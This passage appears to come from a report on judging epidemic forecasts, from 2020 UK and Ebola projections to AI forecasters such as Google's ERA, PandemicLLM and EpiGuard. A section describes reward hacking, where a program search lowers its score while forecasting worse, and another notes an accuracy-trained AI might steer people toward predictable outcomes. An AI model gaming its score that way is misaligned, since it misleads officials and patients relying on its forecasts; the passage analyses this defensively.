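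The government therefore had more recent evidence for a lockdown, and adding the slide weakened its case. In September, critics had attacked Whitty for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) that registered deaths in England and Wales already averaged 197 a day in the last week of October. He complained that the outdated projections had "muddied the waters".

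The Office for Statistics Regulation responded on 5 November, the day the lockdown began. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020), it criticised the government for publishing the sources of the slides' data three days late and for citing the worst-case scenario without sharing its data and assumptions. In a letter to Whitty, *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, Humpherson asked that governments publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they refer to it publicly. Although news reports linked the two complaints, the regulator objected to secrecy and did not rule on whether the forecast was accurate.

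Vallance (2020) replied the next day, in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, that his advisory group had published more than 400 items and that delays could arise because his office did not own the data. In the House of Lords, a health minister called the regulator "100% right" (Hansard, 2020).

Publishing the assumptions would have helped experts, but anyone preparing the slide could have checked the projection faster by comparing its value for the current week with the daily death figures the government published. This comparison would have been fair to the modellers, because the lockdown had not yet started and so could not explain why fewer people had died than projected.

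### Has epidemic forecasting failed as a whole?

Failures like these led Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner to a general verdict in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). Cripps and Tanner had been among the statisticians who measured the coverage of IHME's early intervals. The paper blames poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that swing widely with small changes in the inputs, a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting. One of its examples is New York, where the governor warned in March 2020 that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. In April about 18,600 people were in hospital with the virus. (How far such a gap counts against a forecast depends on what the forecast assumed about restrictions.)

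Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2020) that comparing single numbers with outcomes is the wrong way to test forecasts of fat-tailed quantities. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare extreme values account for much of its total. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed because infections multiply, and most outbreaks stay small while a few kill millions. A government should therefore prepare for the extremes, and a run of outcomes below the forecast does not prove the preparation was foolish.

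A simple fat-tailed distribution shows how strong the argument is. Let the smallest outbreak kill 1,000 people, and let the chance of more than x deaths be (1,000/x) raised to the power 1.1. The median outbreak then kills about 1,900 people, but the mean is 11,000. A forecaster who correctly reports the mean will overestimate the deaths in 93% of outbreaks. In a record of 20 outbreaks, there is a 23% chance that all of them will fall below the forecast, which would make the forecaster look like a habitual alarmist. If the power is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and no point forecast of it is possible.

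This is a good reply to anyone who judges warnings about a new pandemic by whether the worst happened. It applies much less to forecasts of hospital admissions over the next three weeks, because those admissions depend heavily on people who are already infected, and evaluators can check the forecasts in thousands of places and weeks. It also isn't a defense of the early IHME model, which published intervals as well as point forecasts. Intervals that are too narrow are a more serious fault when extreme outcomes are possible. If a forecaster states a 2.5% chance of exceeding some level, evaluators can test that claim over many forecasts, so the forecaster can't answer every miss by appealing to rare disasters.

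The word "failed" is too sweeping, because the US hub's ensemble later proved useful for forecasting deaths, though it broke down for cases in each major wave. The two sides are closer on method than their titles suggest, since Ioannidis and colleagues also want forecasters to publish full distributions and keep checking them. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof, which a better forecast of infections would not settle. Taleb and colleagues think that a small chance of catastrophe justifies early action before the evidence is firm. Ioannidis and colleagues answer that restrictions can also have extreme consequences for health and the economy, and that a government which considers the worst case for the virus must also consider it for the response.

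### Causes that an AI forecaster can share

Google Flu Trends failed because it estimated flu from web searches, and the link between searches and illness changed. Any AI forecaster that learns from indirect measures such as searches, wastewater or insurance claims runs the same risk, and a larger training set does not help if the link changes after training. An agency can guard against this by comparing the level of each estimate, and not just its direction, with a slower, more trusted measure. It should also check every week that the AI is still more accurate than simply using last week's official figure as the estimate.

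Time series foundation models are designed to draw on other data. This can help when local data are scarce, but it can also mislead, since Hawaii had few deaths partly because it differed from the places that supplied the data. An official can ask the supplier to rerun the forecast with the local data altered, for example by halving recent admissions. If the forecast barely changes, it relies mostly on data from elsewhere.

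Any AI forecaster can produce intervals that are too narrow. A language model that writes forecasting code could repeat IHME's mistake with cumulative totals. A reviewer might find that mistake in the code, but nobody could trace it to a specific line in a large trained model. The remedy in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* works for both because it uses only past forecasts and outcomes. It takes the model's largest percentage error for a county over the past five days and extends the next interval by that percentage on either side of the forecast. If the errors behave alike from day to day, the next one has a one-in-six chance of being the largest of the six, so the interval should contain the outcome about 83% of the time. The method will still fail at a turning point, because the next error will no longer resemble the recent ones.

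Language models add a new way for forecasts to be out of date. A model's training data end on a certain date, and unless someone supplies current figures or the model looks them up, its answer may be based on data that are months old. Readers can't tell this from the wording. Policymakers can use the same test that would have caught the problem with the British slide, which is to compare the model's estimate of this week's admissions with the hospitals' own count.

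An agency has to keep running these checks after it adopts a forecaster. Google Flu Trends tracked the CDC's national data well in its first months of public use, so it would probably have passed a trial that winter, just before it missed the pandemic wave.

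## How can a forecast be judged if people acted on it?

Schroeder defended the early IHME model by arguing that its assumptions had failed. Modellers can defend almost any epidemic model this way. If a model projects a catastrophe, governments respond and the catastrophe never comes, modellers can again say that the assumptions failed. Sometimes they are right, but if they can use this defence after every miss, no outcome will ever count against them.

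### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so it has to allow for what governments and the public are likely to do. A scenario projection is a claim about what would happen if named assumptions held, for example that 300 people will need a hospital bed if nobody changes their behaviour. If people do become more careful and only 120 need a bed, a forecast of 300 was wrong, but the projection may still have been right because the situation it described never occurred.

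A broken assumption should excuse a forecast's error only if the modellers stated the assumption beforehand and somebody can check that it failed. The failure must also explain both the direction and the size of the error. Faster vaccination than assumed can explain why there were fewer cases than projected, but not why there were more. Nor can a broken assumption excuse errors that appeared before it failed.

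### Ebola in 2014

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases of Ebola, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected for the CDC that the two countries would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour. They multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* puts the final count for the whole epidemic at 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths.

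The projection covered about seven doublings. Doubling 2,914 cases every 20 days until 20 January gives roughly 400,000, but doubling them every 25 days gives only 150,000. A modest error in the growth rate would therefore have made the projection badly wrong even if nobody had responded. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months. Their checks against new data covered only 11 days in Liberia, where the model was about 9% too high, and 16 days in Sierra Leone, where it was about 7% too low.

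They also projected what would happen if health workers isolated about 70% of patients by late December and buried the dead safely. In that case, the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, report that the model projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia with intervention and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. (The upper figures appear to include an allowance for unreported cases.)

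This match is better evidence for the model than the outcome of the 550,000 forecast, because a large response did take place. But Frieden and Damon, who both worked at the CDC, also infer from the match that isolation increased as the scenario had assumed. The same match cannot establish both that the assumption held and that the model was right. A proper test needs a separate count of isolated patients. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later CDC review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, provides part of that count. It reports that about 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% in safer community settings between 23 September and 31 October.

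Factors other than the official response may also have helped prevent the worst case. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a model fitted to June and July cases in one Liberian county. Even with the real increase in treatment beds, half of the model's simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. The model matched the much lower real count only when the researchers added growing public awareness. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* examines whether the epidemic slowed partly because some people were much more exposed to the virus than others. If so, cases would have fallen short of 550,000 even without a response.

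Frieden and Damon credit the worst-case projection of 550,000 with helping to stimulate a massive international response. They may be right, although they were judging their own agency's model, the CDC's, and governments also had a United Nations assessment of needs. The projection was useful as a warning, but its accuracy was never tested.

### Imperial College's Report 9

The best-known projection of the COVID-19 pandemic came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) simulated individuals in Great Britain and the United States who met at home, at school, at work and in the community. CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020) summarises the worst case, in which there are no control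 measures and each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. In that case, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

Mitigation, which meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it, would still leave about 250,000 dead in Great Britain, as *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* quotes the report. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives the ranges for the two extremes:

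| Policy | Projected deaths in Great Britain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | 410,000 to 550,000 |
| Mitigation | about 250,000 | – |
| Strictest measures | 20,000 | 5,600 to 48,000 |

The ranges come from varying the assumptions, such as how contagious the virus was and how severe the epidemic had to become before restrictions began, so they are not prediction intervals.

The United Kingdom's official count passed 100,000 deaths in late January 2021. This was far below the figure in the table's first row and well above the figure in the last, but Britain had followed none of these policies. It locked down a week after the report, reopened in the summer and locked down again. The count therefore does not refute the projection of 510,000 deaths. It also does not show that lockdowns saved 400,000 lives, because many people would have avoided infection without being ordered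 to.

Evaluators can still test parts of the projection. If 81% of about 65 million people caught the virus and 510,000 died, just under 1% of infections would be fatal, and evaluators can check that figure against surveys of infections and deaths whatever the government does. The decision also depended less on the exact totals than on the comparison between policies. Even with the best mitigation, projected peak demand for critical care was eight times surge capacity, and the policies' relative effectiveness barely changed when Ferguson and colleagues varied how contagious and deadly the virus was.

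### The Swedish projection

In April 2020 researchers adapted the Imperial model to Sweden, which had not locked down, and projected a median of 96,000 deaths by 1 July under the existing policy, with an interval of 52,000 to 183,000. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than 5,000 people had died by 18 June. More than 47,000 people would have had to die in the remaining 13 days for the total to reach even the bottom of the interval.

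The projection's conditions did not hold, because Sweden was already doing more than the modellers assumed. They represented the existing policy as closed high schools and universities, fewer contacts for people over 70, and home quarantine for people with symptoms. But according to *Recognition Gaps and COVID Inequality*, in mid-March the authorities had also asked everyone who could to work from home, and *Public health services in the COVID-19 pandemic* lists bans on gatherings of more than 50 people and on visits to care homes. Two of the modellers later concluded, in *Managing COVID-19 spread with voluntary public-health measures* (2020), that mild rules combined with voluntary precautions had worked about as well as strict rules introduced late.

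This only partly excuses the projection. The advice to work from home was already in force when the modellers made it, so leaving that advice out was their error. They also simulated much stricter policies. The strictest cut projected deaths by about two-thirds, to roughly 32,000, which is still more than six times the actual count under a milder official policy. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the strict measures in the model began only on 10 April, while people had changed their behaviour in March.

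Timing may also explain why the model's epidemic grew so fast. The modellers set the speed of transmission partly from the growth in deaths between 21 March and 6 April. Most people who died in that period had caught the virus before the main precautions began.

To their credit, the modellers had written that serious errors in the data or in the understanding of the virus would show up as a gap between the model and events, and that the model's value should become much clearer within two weeks. The model projected that half of all susceptible Swedes would be infected by late April. Adiga and colleagues report that Sweden's public health agency later estimated the share infected in Stockholm by 1 July at 19%, the highest of the four regions it modelled.

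A model can also be hard to refute if it offers many scenarios. *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* gives scenarios ranging from 5,000 to 41,000 deaths by 1 September, and the one with moderate to strong distancing closely matched deaths up to the end of May. With a range that wide, one scenario was likely to fit. The match supports the model only if separate data, such as mobile phone movements, show that Swedes distanced to that degree.

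### How to score scenarios fairly

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, collected projections from four to nine teams per round. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separated errors in the scenarios' assumptions from errors in the models.

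The researchers first examined the hub's assumptions. In 14 of the 19 cases they could check, the true value fell between the high and low assumptions for at least most of the period. They then removed every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant and kept only the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to events. They chose these scenarios using vaccination and variant data, not the accuracy of the projections. About 31% of the combinations of scenario and week remained, and the errors in those should come mostly from the models rather than the assumptions.

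| Hub ensemble, in the remaining weeks | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| WIS relative to a no-change baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| WIS relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The projections beat the baseline comfortably, even months ahead. They did worse than the four-week forecasts, which usually had more recent data. New variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The hub cancelled another round because Omicron had made it obsolete before release.

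If the models had been accurate, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that errors in the assumptions and errors in the models sometimes cancelled out. Howerton and colleagues also had no good data on how far people complied with restrictions, so they could not check the assumptions about compliance. They suggest that rerunning the models with the values that actually occurred might give a better test.

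The hub's July 2021 round, on the Delta variant, shows why the separation matters. Truelove, Smith and colleagues (2022) report in *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* that the round projected 516,000 cases for 4 to 31 July, but 1,256,000 occurred. For the first nine weeks, cases were above the 95% interval in every scenario. The assumptions about Delta's contagiousness agreed with most later estimates. Howerton and colleagues found that both vaccination scenarios assumed too little vaccination, but that error would, if anything, have made the projections too high. The fault therefore lay elsewhere in the models, and one likely cause is that eight of the nine teams modelled immunity as not fading over time, which left too few people to infect.

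Yet the projections ranked the states by cases per person in almost the right order. The correlation between projected and observed ranks was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. An agency could have used that order to decide which states to send staff to, but a hospital that planned its beds from the projected totals would have had far too few. Some of the order may already have been visible in early July's case counts, so a fair test would compare the projected order with a ranking based only on those counts.

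### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can change the behaviour it depends on. Adiga and colleagues point out that a dire prediction can lead people to act so differently that cases fall, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Researchers use the term "performative" for forecasts that affect their own outcomes in either direction.

Suppose 360 people will need hospital admission in a given week if nobody reacts. Suppose also that each admission in the published forecast, f, makes the public cautious enough to prevent half an admission:

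actual admissions = 360 − ½f

A forecast of 360 admissions leads to 180 and looks twice as high as it should be, while a forecast of 180 leads to 270 and looks much too low. Only a forecast of 240 comes true, because 360 − 120 = 240. Mathematicians call this number a fixed point.

An inaccurate forecast can be better for patients than an accurate one. Suppose hospitals can handle 200 admissions. If a forecast of 240 proves accurate, there are too few beds, but a forecast of 360 leads people to change their behavior enough to keep admissions within capacity. However, a forecaster who expects that reaction and still publishes 360 as a forecast is misleading people, and they may react less next time. The forecaster can give the same warning honestly by presenting 360 as a scenario for what happens *if nobody reacts*.

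The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist if the outcome stays within limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. But government decisions often change abruptly. Suppose a government imposes restrictions whenever the forecast exceeds 200 hospital admissions, and that there will be 120 admissions with restrictions and 300 without. Any forecast above 200 then leads to 120 admissions, and any other forecast leads to 300. No single number can be correct, so the forecaster has to give one for each decision.

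Self-fulfilling forecasts get too much credit for accuracy. Suppose hospitals need 800 courses of a drug and suppliers have 1,000. If a forecaster predicts a shortage, worried hospitals order 400 extra and the drug runs out. If the forecaster predicts no shortage, hospitals order only the 800 they need and there is enough. Either forecast would get a perfect score, but the shortage forecast harms patients. An AI forecaster trained only for accuracy might have an incentive to steer people towards whichever outcome is easier to predict.

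### Scoring an AI forecaster that governments heed

Many decisions barely affect the number being forecast. Opening a surge ward helps hospitals care for patients but doesn't change how many arrive, so evaluators can score a forecast of admissions in the usual way. Closing schools can change admissions, but only after a delay, so evaluators can still count errors in the first days fully against the forecast.

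When a decision affects the outcome, an agency can ask the AI forecaster for a separate forecast under each option and archive them all before it decides. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% chance that hospitals will overflow without restrictions and a 5% chance with them. If the government imposes restrictions and the hospitals cope, evaluators should score the 5% forecast. The supplier should not count the 90% forecast as a success, because it was not tested.

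The untested forecasts are often the most important ones. If a government always imposes restrictions when the risk looks high, it can test forecasts of what would happen without restrictions only in weeks that looked safe. Good scores in those weeks are weak evidence that warnings of a 90% risk are reliable. Comparing regions that received similar forecasts but acted at different times can provide some evidence, although the regions may differ in other ways too.

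A model can also learn the wrong pattern from past responses. Suppose a government imposed restrictions in every past wave once hospital admissions reached 300 a week, and admissions then fell. A model trained on these waves without data on the restrictions could learn that admissions peak at about 300 a week. It would do well in tests on past data. But if officials trusted its forecast of a fall and did not impose restrictions, the wave would keep growing.

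Evaluators can check whether a forecast was wrong because it assumed the wrong policies or vaccination rates by rerunning the forecaster with the ones that actually occurred. This requires the supplier to have kept the exact version that made the forecast. If the error remains, those assumptions were not its main cause. The rerun is useless if the forecaster is a language model that has since learned the outcome from newer training data or can look it up.

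## How well do AI systems forecast now?

The best AI system now forecasts US hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV at least as well as the CDC's ensembles, which combine forecasts from expert teams. Google submitted the system's forecasts weekly during the winter of 2025–26, before anyone knew the outcomes, using an ensemble of AI-written programs. Most other evidence on AI forecasters, including Google's first published result for the same approach, comes from running them on past epidemics, which tends to make them look better than they are.

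### How Google's system writes a forecasting program

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite earlier forecasting programs and scores each new version on past data, here with the weighted interval score (WIS).

The search depends on which program ERA picks to rewrite next. If it always picked the current best, it could spend all its time on small improvements to one idea. Aygün and colleagues instead give every program a priority:

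priority = rank + c × √N ÷ [n × (1 + v)]

Here rank is higher for programs with better scores, and n is the number of programs so far. The visit count, v, starts at 1 and rises by one each time ERA adds a program descended from this one. N is the sum of all visit counts, and c, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the search favours little-explored programs. A program with a visit count of 1 gets ten times the bonus of one with a count of 19. ERA can therefore return to a weaker program and develop it in another direction when the leading ones stop improving.

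The researchers also included short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub in ERA's instructions, and ERA's versions of six scored better than the originals. The other two originals used outside data that ERA did not have. The researchers then asked for 26 hybrids of these models, and 11 scored better than both of the models they combined. These successful hybrids most often used a simple model based on historical averages and a statistical model that extrapolates recent values. ERA's accuracy in this task came largely from combining familiar methods well.

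A better language model also improves scores. On a flu forecasting task, the search reached a weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the main experiments, and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even without a search, the best of many separate attempts by GPT-5 scored 78.0. These scores come from the same data that the researchers used to choose the programs, so they measure how well each system optimised its score and may overstate the gain in real forecasts.

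### The retrospective test of 2024–25

Aygün and colleagues first tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program using the previous six weeks of data, then forecast the current week and the next three. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble (lower is better).

The researchers were right to choose programs on earlier weeks and test them on later ones, but they used data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had corrected many of their early reports. The hub's human teams had made their forecasts from the uncorrected figures. If a state first reported 80 admissions and later raised the number to 110, those teams would have started from 80, while ERA would have started from 110.

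Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much this mattered. They obtained ERA's forecasts from Google and sorted them by how much hospitals later revised the last figure the human teams had.

| Later revision of the last figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
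| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the figures barely changed, and ERA's advantage was largest where it had received much better data. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the overall difference, and forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting was unreliable, accounted for 28%.

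Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of the improvement to the revisions. The table does not quite prove this, because ERA also did 8% better where revisions were only 1% to 5%. But even a small percentage can mean many admissions in a large state. When Bracher and Funk sorted the revisions by number of admissions instead, ERA had no advantage where the revision was at most one admission and a 19% advantage where it was more than 25. Its true skill that season was probably close to the ensemble's, which is still impressive for machine-written software.

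*Nature* published the result even though Aygün and colleagues had acknowledged ignoring differences in the available data. In one report in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the reviewers list public health among the fields outside their expertise and state that they do not assess the validity of the results in those fields. Even when a leading journal has published a result, policymakers still need to check that the forecaster had only the data available at the time.

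### The real-time test of 2025–26

The next winter's test avoided this problem because Google had to submit each forecast before the outcome occurred. According to Google Research (2026), Google began with flu in November 2025 and later joined the CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. It forecast hospital admissions in every state up to four weeks ahead. The revised system combined several AI-written programs into an ensemble instead of picking one.

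Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that this ensemble had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. Their account and Martinson and colleagues' both come from the project. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and one of Martinson's co-authors. But the hubs keep public records of the forecasts, so others can recalculate the scores. Bracher and Funk, who found the flaw in the earlier test, call the real-time performance convincing.

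The evidence for RSV is somewhat weaker. Google Research said in April that no public RSV leaderboard existed and relied on its own analysis. The CDC ensemble for RSV admissions has also drawn on as few as four models, so beating it is less impressive than beating the flu ensemble, which combines dozens. However, RSV forecasters had little past data to learn from, and Martinson and colleagues found that their system worked despite this.

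CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors to the hub ensemble, so the flu comparison was not strictly between AI and humans. One model has little effect on a median of dozens, but the ensemble will become a less useful measure of human skill as more teams submit AI-written forecasts.

A season's average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy at turning points. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) reported that accuracy declined that season when flu visits changed rapidly. Google's system could have led the rankings without solving this problem. Suppose the human ensemble's error averages 1 over 26 calm weeks and 2 over four weeks of rapid change. An AI forecaster that does 10% better in the calm weeks and 20% worse in the other four will still have about 3% less error over the season. A hospital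 deciding whether to open a ward would be better off with the human ensemble in the four weeks that matter most.

Before relying on the AI ensemble for such decisions, officials should ask for its interval coverage for each disease in weeks when admissions were rising quickly. They should also expect model rankings to change. Bracher and Funk point out that a model's relative performance can vary markedly over time, and in most places one season contains only one main wave of each disease.

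### How the search could game its score

A system that tries hundreds of programs can raise its score without forecasting any better, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a log scale prevented it.

Large states dominate the ordinary WIS total, so a search that minimizes it can select a program that forecasts worse in most states. Suppose one large state has a WIS of 200 and ten small states have a WIS of 2 each, for a total of 220. A program that cuts the large state's WIS by 6% but raises each small state's by 50% has a total of 218. The search would select this program even though it forecasts worse in ten of the 11 states. On a log scale, each state has a similar influence. If all 11 states started with equal scores, the same percentage changes would make the total about 45% worse, and the search would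 reject the program.

Martinson and colleagues also added an automated judge to check that programs followed the scientific theories they were supposed to use. Without this check, a search could keep a program described as a transmission model even after rewriting has removed the part that represents transmission.

Google Research's published rankings also use log-transformed values, so they favour systems trained on a log scale. An agency that cares most about the total number of patients should ask for the ordinary WIS as well.

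### Language models that read about the epidemic

ERA uses a language model only to write the forecasting program, while PandemicLLM uses one to make the forecast itself. PandemicLLM's inputs include the text of public health policies and reports of new variants. Lauren Gardner, one of its developers, said in BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* that a pressing challenge was to find out what drives surges and build that information into the models.

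PandemicLLM predicts one of five trends in hospital admissions, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a version trained on data up to the end of May 2021. They ran it without updates on the following 81 weeks in all 50 states and compared it with their own system, also called EpiEvolve, which adds a memory. The table gives the share of correct predictions as new variants became dominant.

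| Period | CDC ensemble | PandemicLLM | EpiEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 39.3% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Omicron BA.1 | 45.8% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Omicron BA.2 | 46.9% | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| Omicron BA.5 | 13.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 16.5% | 45.6% | 58.2% |
| Whole period | 32.5% | 56.1% | 62.9% |

PandemicLLM did well in the first Omicron wave, but its accuracy dropped sharply when BA.5 arrived, more than a year after its training data ended. Even with written information about the new variant, the model could not accurately predict how it would affect hospital admissions.

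EpiEvolve also uses the same kind of language model without changing it, but stores past forecasts with their outcomes. After each week's results arrive, it writes a short note on what went wrong and turns recurring errors into rules. When it makes a new forecast, it retrieves similar cases and gives less weight to those from before the latest shift in conditions. After a new variant took over, EpiEvolve needed two weeks to return to its usual accuracy for the new period, compared with five for PandemicLLM. Retraining the language model every week barely raised overall accuracy, to 56.6%, and left the delay at five weeks. Officials therefore have reason to ask how a forecaster learns from its recent mistakes and how quickly.

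The comparison with the CDC ensemble is much less informative. The ensemble was right about the trend 13.9% of the time during BA.5, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing at random among five trends. But its teams were forecasting numbers of admissions, with suitable uncertainty, rather than naming a trend, and converting their forecasts into categories may have put them at a disadvantage. The categories are also less useful than numbers for planning, since a hospital cannot work out how many beds it needs from "substantial increase".

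Two other studies used language models to supply information to a conventional model. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tested one-week forecasts for 60 Pennsylvania counties during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they gave a language model eight weeks of hospitalisation figures and asked for the next week's, it followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple methods, such as repeating the latest figure. In a second approach, a language model predicted intensive care beds, ventilator use and web searches about loss of smell, and a statistical model used those predictions to forecast hospitalisations. This reduced large errors in several settings but did not always beat the simpler methods.

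Repeating the latest figure was a strong baseline here because the counties reported 14-day averages every week, so consecutive averages shared seven days of data and usually could not differ much. The language model's instructions contained only the county's name and its past numbers. The test is therefore good evidence against asking a chatbot to extend a list of numbers, but it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could use news of a school closure or a new variant.

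Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, gave language models a task closer to their strengths. They took diaries in which French people had recorded their contacts before the pandemic and asked the models which contacts would continue under given restrictions and levels of infection. The answers implied that the average person's daily contacts fell from 12.7 to between 3.2 and 3.7 in the first lockdown, close to the 3.4 estimated from mobility data. They then used these contacts in a conventional epidemic model to forecast hospital admissions.

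The researchers tested the system on 13 consecutive weeks in autumn 2020, forecasting up to four weeks ahead each time. Its average WIS was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model with mobility data and more than 3,000 for three statistical methods. Its 95% intervals contained 96.2% of outcomes, compared with 71% to 83% for the other methods. But one week ahead, it was no better than the best statistical method. Its largest errors came when France introduced its second lockdown, because it had assumed that existing policies would continue and so overestimated how many contacts people would have.

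The longer-range results are promising because contact patterns are hard to measure in time to use them. But 13 overlapping forecasts of one wave in one country are a small test. The language models also came out years after that wave, so their training data could have included descriptions of how people in France responded.

### Models trained on numbers

Developers may pretrain time series foundation models on traffic and economic data as well as disease data. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* compares 17 models' flu forecasts for the US health department's ten regions. The researchers trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, and also tested them on regions left out of the training data. Unlike Aygün and colleagues, they limited the models to the data available on each forecast date.

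The most accurate forecaster was a "mixture of experts", which learns to combine several pretrained models. This fits the long record of ensembles in epidemic forecasting, but the researchers had developed the winning model in earlier work. Pretraining helped most at three and four weeks ahead, especially when the earlier data came from a process similar to flu. An official who needs three weeks to staff a ward would benefit more from pretraining than one who needs a forecast for next week.

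Methods that adapt language models to numerical data did worse than models designed for numbers. This is probably because language models work with separate symbols, and converting continuous quantities, such as the size and slope of an epidemic curve, into something like words can lose information. This result does not apply to ERA, whose language model writes ordinary numerical programs to predict admissions rather than predicting them itself.

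The study scored only point forecasts, so it cannot show whether any of the 17 models gives suitable prediction intervals. A hospital would need to know this before using a model to plan for a bad week.

InfluPaint, another AI model, treats the course of a flu season across the United States as an image and fills in the missing part, using the same kind of method as AI image generators. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports its real-time scores in the CDC's flu hub. In 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 models by WIS, and its 90% intervals contained only 71.7% of outcomes. After its developers improved the training data and the method, it was among the top models in 2024–25. Officials had good reason to ignore the model after its first full results, but a year later those results no longer applied, because an AI forecaster's record covers only the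 version that was scored.

A newer approach lets an AI agent choose the forecasting model. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects official data on more than 50 diseases and picks from over 30 models. The paper reports that, in tests on past outbreaks, the system improved on the strongest alternatives by 9.7% on Chinese data and 14.0% on US data.

EpiGuard picks the model with the smallest error over the most recent stretch of data, which is only as long as the forecast. For a four-week forecast, it would score each of 30 models on only four numbers. Suppose all 30 are equally good, but luck typically moves each model's measured error by 10% in either direction. If the luck is independent, the winner will still look about 20% better than the rest. The method is also likely to pick the wrong model at a turning point, because the best model during four weeks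 of growth is often one that predicts continued growth. Trained ensembles made the same mistake during the Delta wave.

EpiGuard also issues warnings, including its highest level, "critical", whenever the latest count is in the top tenth of past counts. If a disease follows the same pattern every year, this will happen in about one week in ten. An ordinary winter flu peak would then trigger a critical warning every year, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

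### Answering general questions about the future

Some language models forecast events on any subject, such as whether a bill will pass. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions about future events, so neither side can have seen the answers. In autumn 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so officials should not treat that ranking as current.

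A good rank would not be enough to justify using such a model for hospital planning. A score averaged over elections, share prices and sport can hide poor forecasts of disease. A model that can see prediction market prices can also score well by repeating them, but no such price will be available for questions about one city's hospitals. The most useful test would compare the model's probabilities with the hub ensemble's on the same questions, such as whether each state's admissions will exceed a given level in three weeks.

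Calibration also needs a separate check. The older models that Spiro tested were all biased towards "yes". If a model that consistently overestimates by 10 points gives a 30% chance that a hospital will overflow, the better estimate is 20%, and a department that opens a ward at 25% would wrongly open one. A department can correct a consistent bias once it has enough past forecasts from the same model. But if the developer replaces the model every few months, the department may never collect enough forecasts to do so.

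### Why tests on past events flatter AI

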